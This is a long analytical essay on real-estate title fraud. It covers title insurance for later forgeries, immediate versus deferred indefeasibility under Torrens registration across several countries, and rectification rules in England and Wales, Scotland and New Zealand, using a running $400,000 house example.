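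If insurers' 2025 payments followed the same pattern, fraud and forgery would have cost them between $130 million and $270 million, or 0.7% to 1.5% of premiums. But the average fraud or forgery claim on a refinancing cost $206,976, compared with $30,264 for other claims. Investigating and defending the claim accounted for $68,199 of that $206,976. This suggests that the Maine lawyers' figure of $20,000 may be too low for a difficult case, although refinancing claims often concern a lender's mortgage and may be more complicated than an owner's request to cancel a forged deed.

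### Should every policy cover later forgeries?

Sterk proposes requiring title insurers to cover forgery and fraud that occur after the policy date. He argues that this would ease the burden on victims without significantly increasing insurers' costs.

His claim about costs is plausible for forged deeds. If Buyer has a policy, Buyer's insurer already has to pay up to $400,000. Covering Owner as well would add perhaps $20,000 in legal fees, or 5%, to what the industry pays for the same fraud. The increase might be smaller, because an insurer facing clear evidence of forgery has little reason to fund a long defence of Buyer's title.

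Ignoring administrative costs and investment income, Iowa's $175 fee would pay for $20,000 cases as long as no more than one policy in 114 ever led to a claim. At Milliman's average defence cost of $68,199, the limit would be about one policy in 390. Nobody has a reliable national count of forged transfers, but the Maine Association of Realtors heard of only about 25 targeted properties statewide in 2024, including failed attempts. Even if most cases went unreported, the fee looks sufficient at present rates.

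The fee may not stay sufficient, since the insurer collects it once and could face a claim decades later. If forgery becomes more common, the insurer cannot charge existing customers more. The fee also comes from a public programme with a new product, so it is weaker evidence of what a private insurer would need to charge. Insurers have a longer record with the enhanced policy, whose 20% surcharge pays for cover against later forgeries and many other risks.

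Sterk's claim is harder to accept for fraud other than forgery. If a swindler persuades Owner to sign a genuine deed, a good-faith purchaser may be able to keep the house. Owner's insurer could then owe the value of the house, up to the policy amount, instead of a legal fee. It might also have to argue about what Owner understood when signing. Milliman's figures suggest that such disputes can be costly. On refinancings, claims over mental competency, which include the exploitation of elderly people, averaged $18,810 in losses and $50,662 in defence costs. A requirement limited to forgery and impersonation would be much cheaper than one covering every kind of fraud.

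Insurers already sell cover for forgeries committed after the policy date, so they have little basis for calling the risk uninsurable. State law is not a general obstacle either, since most states clearly allow title insurers to cover at least some events after that date, according to an American Bar Association guide. The guide's examples include Florida and Texas, two of the states where the enhanced policy was not available in 2024.

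The industry argues more broadly that claims are a poor measure of what customers receive. First American (2026) calls low claims "a feature, not a bug", because title companies spend the money finding and fixing defects before a sale. Kenneth Trepeta of RESPRO, a trade group for real estate service companies, told regulators that new rules and worries about wire and deed fraud had given title agents more work and raised their costs.

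This is a reasonable explanation of why title insurance pays out less than fire insurance. It applies less to Sterk's proposal, because a search at purchase cannot remove the risk that someone will forge the owner's signature years later. Insuring against that risk takes little work in advance, so a much larger share of the premium could go towards claims.

The industry's critics doubt that all of its expenses are necessary. Birny Birnbaum of the Center for Economic Justice, a consumer group, told regulators that reported expenses are not necessarily reasonable. Sterk's earlier article argued that title insurance is priced above what it costs to produce, even after allowing for searches. Buyers rarely compare prices for something they buy once as a small part of a large transaction, and four companies held 85% of the market, as he noted in *Title Insurance*. His preferred remedy was to make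 lenders bear more of the cost, since they deal with insurers repeatedly and have the leverage to bargain.

That criticism complicates his later proposal. If buyers do not shop around, insurers could raise premiums by more than the new cover costs them, unless regulators limited the increase. An extra $175 would add about 10% to a $1,680 premium, so even a cheap addition would be noticeable across millions of policies.

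A requirement that applied only to new policies would also take a long time to reach the people Sterk most wants to help. An elderly owner who bought in 1985 would get nothing from it, nor would someone who inherited a house that nobody had ever insured. Legislators could extend the coverage to existing standard policies, but insurers would then owe benefits they had never charged for. ALTA 49.1 lets holders of those policies buy the protection now, if their insurer offers it and they know to ask.

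## Torrens registration: immediate and deferred indefeasibility

A title insurer pays for a defect in the title but does not remove it. Torrens registration can remove it, because ownership comes from the entry in the state's register, not the deed. Once the registry enters Buyer as the owner of the $400,000 house, Buyer may own it, even though Owner never signed anything. Judges have disagreed since the nineteenth century about whether Buyer gets secure title on registration or only the next innocent buyer does.

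### Title by registration and the fraud exception

Under a Torrens statute, ownership passes when the registrar changes the register. The Australian land lawyer John Baalman, quoted in McCall's *Indefeasibility Re-examined* (1971), wrote that this arrangement "devalues common law instruments and imports magic to the Registrar's seal".

Lawyers call a registered title "indefeasible" when rival claimants to the land cannot defeat it, though the protection is weaker than the word suggests. Registered owners still have to keep their own promises, so if Buyer had agreed to sell the house to a neighbour, the neighbour could enforce the contract. Torrens statutes also list exceptions, and the most important is fraud.

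Every seller impersonation involves fraud, so an exception covering anyone's fraud would leave innocent buyers with no protection. In *Assets Co v Mere Roihi* (1905), the Privy Council, the London court that heard final appeals from British colonies, limited the exception to actual dishonesty by the registered person or their agents. If Impostor had put the house in Impostor's own name, Owner could recover it. But Impostor's dishonesty does not count against Buyer unless Buyer was part of the fraud.

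The University of Melbourne's *A Statutory Exception to Immediate Indefeasibility Explained* discusses *Cassegrain* (2015), in which Australia's High Court applied this limit to a married couple. Claude Cassegrain dishonestly had a family company transfer land to himself and his wife, Felicity. Felicity's half was secure because nobody proved that she was dishonest or that Claude had acted as her agent. Claude later transferred his half to her, but that half was not secure because she paid only a nominal sum for it.

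### Gibbs v Messer and the invented owner

Mrs Messer owned land in Victoria. Before going overseas, she left her certificate of title with her solicitor, Cresswell. He forged a transfer to "Hugh Cameron", a person he had invented, and the registry entered Cameron as the owner. Then, claiming to be Cameron's agent, Cresswell borrowed £3,000 from the McIntyres and gave them a forged mortgage in Cameron's name. They registered the mortgage, and Cresswell disappeared.

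The Victorian courts upheld the mortgage. They reasoned that Cresswell had in effect adopted the name Cameron, so the McIntyres had dealt with the registered owner. In *Gibbs v Messer* (1891), the Privy Council disagreed and gave Messer her land back free of the mortgage.

Lord Watson explained that the statute was meant to spare buyers from investigating how the registered owner had acquired the land. It therefore protected people who dealt with the registered owner, but the McIntyres had dealt with a forger using the registered owner's name. They should have confirmed that Cresswell's supposed client existed and had signed the mortgage. "If they accept a forgery", he wrote, "they must bear the consequences."

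He added that the McIntyres would have had a valid mortgage if Cameron had been a real person who signed it himself. That would have been so even if Cameron knew about Cresswell's fraud, as long as the McIntyres did not.

Lord Watson also wrote that a forged transfer gives no secure title to the person who takes under it, but that a later good-faith purchaser can derive good title from it. This rule is called deferred indefeasibility. Teh (1974), in *Breskvar v. Wall*, pointed out a gap in the reasoning. If the forged transfer gives Buyer nothing, it is hard to see how Buyer can pass good title to Second Buyer. The rule makes more sense if Buyer acquires a title that Owner can set aside until Second Buyer registers. Buyer's position then resembles that of someone holding a voidable deed.

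For about 75 years, lawyers disagreed about how much *Gibbs* had decided. On a broad reading, nobody who takes directly under a forged document gets secure title. On a narrow reading, the McIntyres lost only because Cameron did not exist. The broad reading gained ground in Australia with *Clements v Ellis* (1934). A buyer had paid for a house free of its existing mortgage, but an agent had forged the discharge. The High Court split two to two, so the trial judge's decision against the buyer stood. According to *The Duel between Immediate and Deferred Indefeasibility* (1999), Justice Dixon's opinion against the buyer was so influential that it established the deferred rule in Australia for some thirty years.

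### Frazer v Walker and Breskvar v Wall

Mr and Mrs Frazer owned a farm in New Zealand. Mrs Frazer borrowed £3,000 from the Radomskis and gave them a mortgage on the farm, forging her husband's signature. When the loan went unpaid, the Radomskis sold the farm to Walker, who became the registered owner and sued for possession. Mr Frazer asked the court to restore the couple's title. The Radomskis and Walker had all acted in good faith.

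In the Privy Council's *Frazer v Walker* (1967), Walker would have won under either rule, because he was a later purchaser who relied on a mortgage already on the register. But Lord Wilberforce also considered the Radomskis, who had dealt with the forger. He held that their mortgage was secure as soon as they registered it, a rule known as immediate indefeasibility. The statute barred claims against a registered owner or mortgage lender except in listed cases, and an innocent person's registration under a forged document was not one of them. Lord Wilberforce discussed *Gibbs* briefly, treating it as a case about people who had dealt with a fictitious owner.

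The High Court of Australia followed in *Breskvar v Wall* (1971). The Breskvars had borrowed money from Petrie and given him a signed transfer of their land as security, with the recipient's name left blank. Queensland law made a blank transfer void. Petrie dishonestly filled in the name of his grandson, Wall, who became the registered owner and agreed to sell the land to an innocent company. The Breskvars discovered the fraud before the company registered.

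The court held that registration could give title even when the transfer was void, so Wall had become the owner. The Breskvars could have recovered the land from him because of the fraud, but until they did, he could sell it. The court preferred the company's claim to the Breskvars' because the Breskvars had given Petrie the documents that made the fraud possible. An owner who had signed nothing would have a stronger case against a buyer who had not yet registered.

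The deferred rule briefly returned in Victoria, where the Law Reform Commission had recommended its return in 1987. In *Chasfild v Taranto* (1990), a couple gave up their certificate of title while seeking a loan, and someone forged their signatures on a mortgage securing $100,000. Justice Gray removed the mortgage from the register, although the lender was innocent. He argued that Victoria had changed its statute in 1954 so that fraud by anyone involved in the registration could defeat a first taker's title. But Teh, in *Deferred Indefeasibility of Title in Victoria?* (1991), argued that the 1954 changes only tidied up older provisions, and other Victorian judges soon refused to follow Gray.

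Teh noted that Australian law was never entirely uniform. South Australia's statute expressly voided a title obtained by forgery but protected a later good-faith purchaser. New South Wales moved the other way in 1970, amending its statute to protect buyers whose seller had registered under a void document.

### The $400,000 house under both rules

The table leaves aside legal fees and any payment from a compensation fund.

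| What happens | Immediate indefeasibility | Deferred indefeasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer is the registered owner when Owner discovers the fraud | Buyer keeps the house, subject to Lender's mortgage. Owner loses $400,000. | Owner recovers the house. Buyer loses $100,000 in cash and still owes Lender $300,000. The mortgage may or may not survive. |
| Buyer has already sold to Second Buyer for $400,000 | Second Buyer keeps the house. Owner loses $400,000. | Second Buyer keeps the house. Owner loses $400,000. |
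| Impostor borrows $300,000 by forging a mortgage in Owner's name | Owner keeps the house, but Lender can enforce the mortgage. Owner may lose $300,000. | Owner keeps the house free of the mortgage. Lender loses $300,000. |

Under the deferred rule, Owner therefore has to discover the fraud before Buyer resells. In a recording system, Owner could have reclaimed the house even from Second Buyer. The deferred rule normally protects Second Buyer only if Second Buyer paid for the house. If Buyer had given it to a relative instead, Owner could usually recover it.

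Lender's position under the deferred rule is harder to work out. Buyer is a real person who signed the mortgage, so on Lord Watson's reasoning Lender might seem to have dealt with the registered owner. But under Dixon's opinion in *Clements*, a person must deal with someone already on the register. Lender would fail that test because a lender usually pays before the registry has entered the buyer's name.

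An Alberta appeal court rejected that requirement in *Essery v Essery* (1948). The registry had registered one buyer and replaced him with a second two minutes later. The court protected the second buyer and his lender, reasoning that people naturally complete linked transactions together and shouldn't lose their rights because the registry needs time to process paperwork.

If a court took Alberta's approach to the running example, the deferred rule would return the house to Owner, but with Lender's $300,000 mortgage still on it. Owner would then depend on Buyer to keep repaying a loan for a house Buyer had lost. If Buyer stopped paying, Lender could sell the house, leaving Owner with about $100,000.

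Under the immediate rule, registration can make a forged mortgage valid, but it does not make Owner a party to a loan agreement that Owner never signed. Some Australian courts have held that a forged mortgage secured nothing because it covered only money owed under a separate agreement, which was also forged. Whether the mortgage secures Lender's $300,000 can therefore depend on its wording.

### Malaysia and the search for the first purchaser

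Section 340(1) of Malaysia's National Land Code makes a registered owner's title indefeasible. Subsection (2) allows challenges to that title in certain cases, expressly including those where someone obtained registration by forgery. Under subsection (3), the title remains open to challenge after a further transfer, but a proviso protects anyone who bought in good faith and for value.

In *Adorna Properties v Boonsom Boonyanit* (2001), an impostor had sold a Thai woman's land in Penang to Adorna, an innocent company. The Federal Court, Malaysia's highest court, let Adorna keep the land. It read the proviso as also limiting subsection (2), so the proviso protected an innocent buyer despite the forgery, even one who had bought directly from the impostor.

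The Federal Court reversed its position in *Tan Ying Hong v Tan Sian San* (2010). Someone had mortgaged Tan's land to a bank using a forged power of attorney, a document authorising one person to act for another. The court held that the proviso applied only to later purchasers under subsection (3). The bank's good faith was irrelevant because its registration depended on a forgery. Lawyers generally describe the two decisions as a move from immediate to deferred indefeasibility.

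Kang (2025), in *An Epitaph for an Error*, argues that this description misreads the statute and that section 340 provides both immediate and deferred indefeasibility, depending on the circumstances. On his reading, everyone gets an indefeasible title on registration, some people can lose that indefeasibility because of a listed defect, and a good-faith purchaser regains it. He wants courts to apply these steps in order instead of choosing one label for the whole section.

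In the basic version of the running example, Kang's approach gives the same result as deferred indefeasibility. Buyer loses to Owner because the transfer is forged, and Second Buyer wins under the proviso. Kang's argument matters more when the person between the forger and the final buyer is not an ordinary purchaser.

In *Setiakon Engineering v Mak Yan Tai* (2024), a fraudster named Chia Moy used a court judgment to have land registered in the name of Lim Moy. Acting as Lim Moy's attorney, Chia Moy sold the land to a company called Paragon for RM15 million, which Paragon apparently never paid. Paragon sold it to Setiakon for RM17 million. A majority of the Federal Court held that Paragon was not a purchaser because nobody had proved that it paid. Setiakon therefore counted as the first purchaser and could lose the land even if it had acted in good faith.

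Kang objects that the proviso requires the person now claiming the land to have acted in good faith and paid for it, but does not require earlier owners to have been genuine purchasers. The wording he quotes supports him. Under the majority's approach, Setiakon also could not protect itself by checking the register, because the register would not show whether Paragon had paid.

The majority also saw warning signs in Paragon's youthful directors, small capital and quick resale. Kang replies that these facts don't show whether Setiakon knew of Chia Moy's original fraud. That seems too strict, because a buyer who sees signs of a sham seller has some reason to suspect the seller's title, even without knowing the details of the fraud. But on Kang's reading, a court could have weighed that evidence when deciding whether Setiakon acted in good faith, so it did not need to rule out the company's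 protection in advance.

### Ontario and British Columbia

Ontario's courts have also had to decide how far removed from the forgery a purchaser or lender must be to be protected. In 2004, the Toronto property lawyer Sidney Troister described a common fraud in which "Mr. X" used a forged transfer to become the registered owner of someone else's house and then mortgaged it. Troister thought the mortgage would be valid if Mr. X had registered under his real name and signed the mortgage himself, so the true owners would recover their house with the new mortgage on it. The mortgage would be invalid if Mr. X had used an invented name or posed as another real person.

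In 2005 the province's Court of Appeal went further in lenders' favour, upholding mortgages that a woman had granted over a family home using a forged power of attorney from her husband. The legislature responded in 2006, and Ontario's *Land Titles Act* (1990) now defines a "fraudulent instrument" to include a document through which a "fraudulent person" purports to receive or transfer land. A fraudulent person is the document's forger, a fictitious person, or someone who knowingly poses as the registered owner. Registering such a document no longer gives it legal effect.

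The Court of Appeal took a similar position in *Lawrence v Maple Trust* (2007), which concerned an earlier fraud. An impostor posed as Susan Lawrence and transferred her home to an accomplice using the name Thomas Wright, who then mortgaged it to Maple Trust. According to Law Times' *Ruling returns title on home to fraud victim*, Maple Trust argued for immediate indefeasibility, while the provincial government supported the deferred rule. The court agreed with the government and cancelled the mortgage.

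The judges divided the parties into an original owner, an "intermediate owner" who deals with the fraudster, and a "deferred owner" who deals with the intermediate owner. In the passage Marr and Hartman quote, the court reasoned that Maple Trust, as the intermediate owner, "had an opportunity to avoid the fraud". Lawrence had no such opportunity, and neither does a deferred owner, who therefore gets good title. LAWPRO's *Clear register not a guarantee* (2015) adds that if Maple Trust had passed its interest to an innocent third party, that party would have been safe.

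The Ontario decision goes further against lenders than *Gibbs*. Lord Watson would have upheld a mortgage that a real Cameron had signed, even if Cameron knew about the forgery. The Ontario court held that Wright, who had obtained the title by fraud, was never truly a registered owner and so could not give Maple Trust a valid mortgage. A forger in Ontario therefore cannot give a lender good security just by registering an accomplice first.

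Later in 2007, another Ontario court decided *Reviczky v Meleknia*, whose facts almost exactly match the running example. A fraudster had sold Reviczky's house to Meleknia, who borrowed most of the price from a bank. According to Wise Law Blog (2008), the bank argued that Meleknia was the intermediate owner and that the bank was a protected deferred owner. The court ruled for Reviczky, treating the opportunity to avoid the fraud as central. Under that decision, Owner would recover the house free of Lender's mortgage.

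The result is understandable, because the bank was financing the fraudulent sale and could have insisted on better checks before paying. But the bank had less reason than Maple Trust to suspect fraud, because its borrower was genuine. The 2006 amendment also preserves genuine documents registered after a fraudulent one. A lender today could argue that this covers a mortgage that Buyer really signed.

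Ontario's protection does not cover every kind of impersonation. In *Froom v Lafontaine* (2023), Lafontaine gained control of a company through alleged fraud and then mortgaged its property. Mondaq's *Court of Appeal holds mortgage not fraudulent despite misappropriated corporate authority* explains that the mortgage stood because Lafontaine had authority to act for the company at the time. If Owner held the house through a company, a fraudster who took over the company's official records might therefore do more damage than one who forged Owner's signature.

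British Columbia treats buyers and lenders differently. Under section 25.1 of its Land Title Act, a person who registers a void document generally gets nothing, unless they bought full ownership in good faith and for value. Buyer would therefore keep the house, as under immediate indefeasibility. Lender's mortgage would also stand, because Buyer had become the owner and signed it. If Impostor forged only a mortgage in Owner's name, Lender would get nothing.

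The province's Court of Appeal applied the rule strictly against lenders in *Gill v Bucholtz* (2009). A forger had transferred Gill's property to an accomplice, who became the registered owner and mortgaged it. The court cancelled the mortgages, although the lenders were innocent and had relied on the register.

One argument for the split is that a buyer wants a particular home, while a lender wants its money back and can spread losses over many loans. Oddly, though, the split means that British Columbia protects Owner from a forged $300,000 mortgage but not from a forged sale of the whole $400,000 house.

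### Synthetic identities and the fictitious owner

In *Frazer*, the Privy Council distinguished *Gibbs* rather than overruling it, so a mortgage from an invented owner may still fail in countries that otherwise follow the immediate rule. This exception is hard to reconcile with the reasoning in *Frazer*. If registration makes a mortgage valid whether or not the owner signed it, the McIntyres' mortgage should have been valid too. Cameron did not exist and Mr Frazer's wife forged his signature, but both mortgages were registered. A modern court might therefore abandon the exception, although a lender would be unwise to count on it.

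The exception could matter when a fraudster uses a synthetic identity as a sham buyer. Suppose Impostor forges a transfer of Owner's house to an invented person, then mortgages the house to Lender for $300,000 in that person's name. The facts match those of *Gibbs*, except that the identity documents are more convincing. Owner should recover the house free of the mortgage, even under immediate indefeasibility.

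Suppose instead that Impostor transfers the house to Dana, a real person whose identity Impostor has stolen, and then forges a mortgage in Dana's name. Because Dana exists, the case looks more like *Frazer*. Under the immediate rule, Lender's mortgage would probably be good, and Owner would recover the house subject to a $300,000 debt. The outcome therefore depends on whether the name on the register belongs to a real person. Owner has no control over that, and Lender may see equally convincing documents in either case.

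Because synthetic identities often include some real data, courts also need to decide what counts as fictitious. In 2017, an Ontario trial judge read the word very broadly, in a decision Mikkola (2018) criticises in *Fraud, fiction and the Land Titles Act*. A landowner named Bertrand had sold his land after falsely swearing that he was not the Denis Bertrand who owed creditors more than $350,000. The judge held that he had sold it as a fictitious person, although he was the real owner and had signed the transfer himself. The buyer lost the land, and Bertrand regained his share even though he had already been paid.

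In 2019, Ontario's Divisional Court adopted a narrower definition of a fictitious person as one who does not exist, such as a false identity created to transfer title, according to Mondaq's *Mortgage provided by corporate borrower not a fraudulent instrument*. A synthetic identity fits this definition even if it includes a real person's licence number, because no real person matches the whole identity. The definition excludes an impersonated owner, but the Ontario statute covers impersonation separately.

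The distinction matters less under the deferred rule. According to Troister, the lender loses whether the registered owner is invented or impersonated, because the registered owner did not sign in either case. After *Lawrence*, a lender that deals directly with a real accomplice also loses.

### The case for each rule

The usual argument for immediate indefeasibility is that people should be able to buy land without worrying about hidden defects. In *Clements*, Justice Evatt, who favoured the immediate rule, warned that a buyer might find it hard to establish that the seller was the person named on the register. If an agent signed for the seller, the buyer would also have to check the agent's authority. Teh, criticising *Chasfild*, similarly predicted that buyers would hesitate to pay if they could lose the land because of a forgery.

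McCall persuasively replies that the deferred rule also spares buyers from investigating past transfers, because an old forgery cannot hurt an innocent person who buys from the registered owner. Buyer only has to confirm that the seller is that owner. That may be difficult, but Buyer and Lender take part in the sale and can refuse to proceed, whereas Owner usually doesn't know about it.

Dixon gave the strongest argument for the deferred rule. He thought the law should destroy an existing owner's title only when necessary to protect someone who later relied on the register. Second Buyer meets that test, but Buyer does not, because the register correctly named Owner and nothing on it caused Buyer's mistake.

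Defenders of the immediate rule can reply that Buyer may have had no practical opportunity to avoid the fraud. Under the deferred rule, a buyer who examines an excellent forged passport loses the house, just like one who checks nothing. Buyer's title also remains open to challenge while Buyer keeps the house, whereas a speculator who resells within a month passes secure title to the next purchaser. This reply is a serious objection to the Ontario court's reasoning, which relies on the opportunity to avoid fraud. It is a weaker objection to Dixon's argument, because he did not claim that Buyer was careless.

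The wording of the statute has often mattered more than either argument. *Frazer* depended on a list of exceptions that did not cover innocent people who registered forged documents, while the Malaysian and South Australian statutes mention forgery expressly. In *Vassos v State Bank of South Australia* (1993), one of the Victorian decisions that rejected *Chasfild*, Justice Hayne called immediate and deferred indefeasibility "convenient shorthand expressions" and warned against using them to interpret a statute. Kang makes a similar complaint about Malaysian courts three decades later.

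McCall would accept either rule if the innocent person who lost the land was compensated. But he warned that an owner who lost land under the immediate rule might not qualify for payment from the state's fund.

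## Registers that can be corrected: England and Wales, Scotland and New Zealand

Under immediate indefeasibility, an innocent buyer needs only to register, while under the deferred rule it also matters whether the buyer dealt with the forger or bought later. Some registration systems give more weight to other facts, such as who is living in the house. In England and Wales, Scotland and New Zealand, a court or registrar can sometimes put the original owner back on the register after a forgery, which English lawyers call rectification. The loser can usually claim compensation from the state, so most disputes are about which party gets the house and which gets the money instead.

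### England and Wales: who is in possession

Section 58 of the Land Registration Act 2002 makes the person named on the register the legal owner, even if the transfer to them was void. Once the registry enters Buyer in place of Owner, Buyer owns the house, as under immediate indefeasibility. But Schedule 4 allows a court or the registrar to correct mistakes in the register. *Updating the Land Registration Act 2002* (2018), a report by the Law Commission of England and Wales, calls this "qualified indefeasibility".

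Broadly, a mistake is an entry that the registrar would not have made if they had known the true facts at the time. An entry based on a forged transfer is a mistake because the transfer was void from the start. An entry based on a voidable transfer is not a mistake if nobody had set the transfer aside when the entry was made, and later events cannot turn it into one. An owner who was tricked into selling is therefore in a weaker position than one whose signature was forged.

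The court must correct a mistake unless exceptional circumstances justify leaving it. But if the registered owner is in possession of the land, personally or through a tenant, the court normally needs the owner's consent to correct the register. It can act without consent only if the owner caused or substantially contributed to the mistake through fraud or lack of proper care, or if leaving the mistake in place would be unjust. The Law Commission defends this extra protection by arguing that losing land you live on or rely on is more likely to cause harm that money cannot repair.

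If a careful Buyer has moved into the house, Buyer normally keeps it and Owner receives compensation. If Owner or Owner's tenant still lives there, the court normally restores Owner's title and Buyer receives compensation. Owner also has the advantage if the property is empty.

That advantage can disappear before Owner knows about the fraud. In the Massachusetts case described earlier, the buyer of a couple's vacant land had started building a house on it. Under English law, the building work could have put the buyer in possession and made it much harder for the couple to recover their land.

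### Why Swift 1st was paid for a forged mortgage

A lender does not usually possess the land, so a court will normally remove a forged mortgage. In *Swift 1st Ltd v The Chief Land Registrar* (2015), the Court of Appeal decided whether the lender then receives compensation.

Mrs Rani owned and lived in a house in Ilford, east London. In April 2006, someone forged a mortgage on it to secure a £32,000 loan from GE Money. In May, someone forged another to secure a £64,500 loan from Swift 1st. Swift used £34,403 of its loan to pay off GE Money and sent the rest to Rani by cheque, but she never received the money. When the interest went unpaid, Swift sued for possession of the house. Rani said both mortgages were forgeries, Swift accepted this, and in January 2009 the court ordered the registry to delete Swift's mortgage.

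Swift then claimed compensation, and a High Court judge awarded it £90,658.99. The Chief Land Registrar appealed, arguing that Swift had lost nothing. Under a 1933 decision, *Chowood*, a registered owner suffers no loss when the registry alters the register to show a right that already bound them. Rani had a right to have the forged mortgage removed, and because she was living in the house, that right bound Swift even though it was not on the register. The Registrar therefore argued that Swift's mortgage had never been enforceable against her.

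Lord Justice Patten rejected the Registrar's argument because Parliament had made special provision for forgery, which the argument would have undone. In 1906, the Court of Appeal had refused to compensate a Mr Odell, who had paid for a mortgage transferred to him with a forged document, because the forgery had given him nothing to lose. Parliament reversed that result in 1925, and the 2002 Act kept the change. The Act treats a person who claims in good faith under a forged document as having suffered a loss "as if the disposition had not been forged". If Rani had really signed the mortgage, Swift would have had valid security, and deleting it would have caused a loss.

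Patten said he had found the question difficult because *Chowood* and the 1906 decision had reached the same conclusion for different reasons. But he thought Parliament would have been clearer if it had wanted to deny compensation whenever the victim of a forgery was living in the property. His two colleagues agreed, so Rani kept her home free of the mortgage and Swift kept its award.

The court also rejected part of *Malory*, a 2002 decision under which an innocent buyer who registered a forged transfer received only a bare legal title, while the original owner kept the benefit of ownership. Under *Malory*, Buyer would have lost little when the court restored Owner, and so would have had little basis for compensation.

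*Swift* left other innocent people unprotected because it relied on what the Law Commission calls a "creative interpretation" of a provision that covers only forgery. If a transfer is void for some other reason and the original owner is still living in the house, the buyer could lose the house and get no compensation. Second Buyer might have the same problem, because the transfer from Buyer is genuine. The Commission recommended that the Act state that the ability to seek rectification is not a property right. It would then no longer bind a buyer or lender in advance, so the argument that they had nothing to lose would fail.

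### The Law Commission's ten-year limit

The Commission also wanted to change who gets the land. Under the 2002 Act, an owner who is still living in the house after a forgery benefits only from the general presumption in favour of correction, while a registered buyer who has moved in gets the stronger protection described above. The Commission proposed restoring an owner still in possession unless it would be unjust, and 27 of the 30 respondents on this point agreed.

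Its proposal for a time limit was more controversial. At present, Owner can ask for rectification at any time. Under the proposal, Owner would lose that option ten years after the mistake, unless Owner was still in possession or the registered owner had contributed to the mistake through fraud or lack of proper care. Owner could still claim compensation.

One respondent, Martin Wood, imagined a judge having to refuse a correction that justice required, even though the judge would have ordered it without hesitation before the ten years expired. HM Land Registry called the ten-year limit "a solution without a problem" and suggested it would change the result in few cases. The Law Commission replied that without a limit, neither Buyer nor anyone who buys from Buyer is ever fully secure. It thought the public interest in settled titles should prevail after ten years.

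The limit would mostly affect absent owners, since it would not apply to anyone still in possession. It would run from the date of the mistake, so an owner living abroad could lose the right to recover a vacant plot before hearing of the forgery. That is a drawback, but compensation is a better substitute for a plot the owner has not visited in ten years than for a home.

The Commission also wanted Parliament to clarify Second Buyer's position. The 2002 Act does not say whether Second Buyer's registration counts as a mistake, and the leading decision is by a deputy adjudicator, so a higher court could overrule it. Similar doubt applies to a mortgage that Buyer grants to Lender.

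Parliament has not enacted these proposals. In 2021 the government accepted 40 of the report's 53 recommendations, declined three and left ten for further consideration. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Report on the implementation of Law Commission recommendations* (2026), HM Land Registry is still exploring options for legislation.

### Scotland: a year of possession

Scotland used to have a rule similar to England's. Under a 1979 Act, registration gave Buyer ownership even if the deed was forged, and Buyer could usually keep the land if in possession. The Land Registration etc. (Scotland) Act 2012, which took effect in December 2014, ended that rule. According to Edinburgh Law School's *Scottish land registration reform*, the work of two Scottish Law Commissioners, Kenneth Reid and George Gretton, led to the Act.

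If a forged deed is registered, Owner now remains the owner even while the register names Buyer. The Keeper, the official in charge of the register, must correct the error once it is clear. Buyer can generally claim compensation from the Keeper, who guarantees the register's accuracy to people who register in good faith.

Section 86 of the Act protects a later good-faith buyer once Buyer, or Buyer and Second Buyer between them, have possessed the land openly and peaceably for a continuous year. The Keeper must not have learned of the error during that year. If Buyer lived in the house for 14 months before selling it, Second Buyer becomes the owner on registration. If Buyer lived there for eight months, Second Buyer becomes the owner after another four months of possession. In either case, Owner loses the house and can claim compensation.

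Under ordinary deferred indefeasibility, a forger can transfer a house to an accomplice, who can sell it to an innocent buyer a few days later, and the owner then cannot recover it. In Scotland, the accomplice or the innocent buyer would first have to occupy the house openly for a year, which gives the owner, a tenant or a neighbour time to notice. If the owner's tenant stays in the house throughout, the year never begins. The delay offers less protection to the owner of a remote plot that nobody visits.

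Section 86 does not help Buyer, who dealt with the forger, however long Buyer lives in the house, so a family can lose its home after three years there, even if the owner has never lived in it.

### New Zealand: manifest injustice

New Zealand's *Land Transfer Act 2017* kept the immediate indefeasibility of *Frazer v Walker*, so a person who registers as owner gets a title that others generally cannot set aside. This is true even if the person acquired the land from someone fictitious, so the exception in *Gibbs v Messer* for invented owners does not apply. But the Act also gave the High Court a new power to cancel an innocent person's registration.

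The power covers owners who lost land, or suffered another loss, because someone else registered under a void or voidable document. The owner must apply within six months of when they discovered, or reasonably should have discovered, the registration. The court can act only if leaving the register as it is would be "manifestly unjust", and forgery alone does not meet that test. The owner must also show that money could not properly address the injustice. If Buyer has already transferred the house to a third person acting in good faith, the court cannot intervene.

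In deciding whether the result is manifestly unjust, the court can consider who occupies the land, how long each party has owned or occupied it, what they have built on it, and whether it has special significance for either of them. It can also consider how each party behaved and whether the dispute concerns ownership or a mortgage. If the court restores Owner's title, Buyer can claim compensation from the government.

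In *Mr Frazer versus Mr Walker*, the law professor France-Hudson asks whether this power would have saved Mr Frazer's farm. Mrs Frazer had forged a mortgage to the Radomskis, who then sold the farm to Walker under it. France-Hudson thinks a court would probably have left the mortgage in place, because the Radomskis had acted in good faith and Mr Frazer could have used government compensation to pay off the debt.

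Frazer's claim against Walker is harder to predict. The Act applies to a person who registered "by" a void or voidable document, but Walker registered through a genuine transfer from the Radomskis. The court might therefore have no power over his title. The protection for third persons may not cover Walker either, because it refers to someone who receives the same interest the earlier person held. The Radomskis held a mortgage, and Walker received the farm. France-Hudson argues that Walker should not be worse off than someone who had bought the mortgage from the Radomskis, and expects that he would still win.

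Courts have so far used the power cautiously. In *Scott v Rawenata* (2022), the registrar had mistakenly registered a court order that put land in the names of the wrong people. The court restored the applicant, whose connection with the land went back decades, and the people wrongly named did not object. This was the only successful application France-Hudson had found by 2025, and it did not involve forgery.

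In *Mau Whenua v Shelly Bay Investments* (2019), opponents of a land sale alleged that trustees had breached their duties. The judge said the power to correct the register did not apply without a void or voidable document, and that the threshold for manifest injustice was high in any case. In *Kaimai Properties* (2023), a landowner wanted to escape a conservation covenant it knew about when it bought the land. The court said any application would have been far too late and there was no injustice.

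### Reid's argument that some titles must be insecure

New Zealand's reform tries to keep Buyer's title secure while giving Owner a chance of recovering the land. Kenneth Reid's *Indefeasibility of Title* (2020) compares the Scottish and New Zealand reforms and argues that no rule can make both titles fully secure. Building on Thomas Mapp's work on Torrens registration, Reid reasons that registering an invalid deed inevitably produces a defeasible title (one that somebody else can defeat). Legislation can move this weakness from one person to another but cannot remove it.

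Under the deferred rule, Buyer risks losing title. The immediate rule shifts that risk to Owner, but Buyer could then lose title through a later forgery. The immediate rule therefore protects people against errors in the deed they register, but lacks the deferred rule's protection against a deed that someone else later registers without their knowledge.

Cooper, in *The Versatility of State Indemnity Provisions*, similarly advises a registered owner to look for dangers in the past and the future. Reid adds that the two dangers are equally likely to cost someone their land, because each forgery leaves one innocent person without the property under either rule. In that sense, titles are no safer in an immediate system than in a deferred one.

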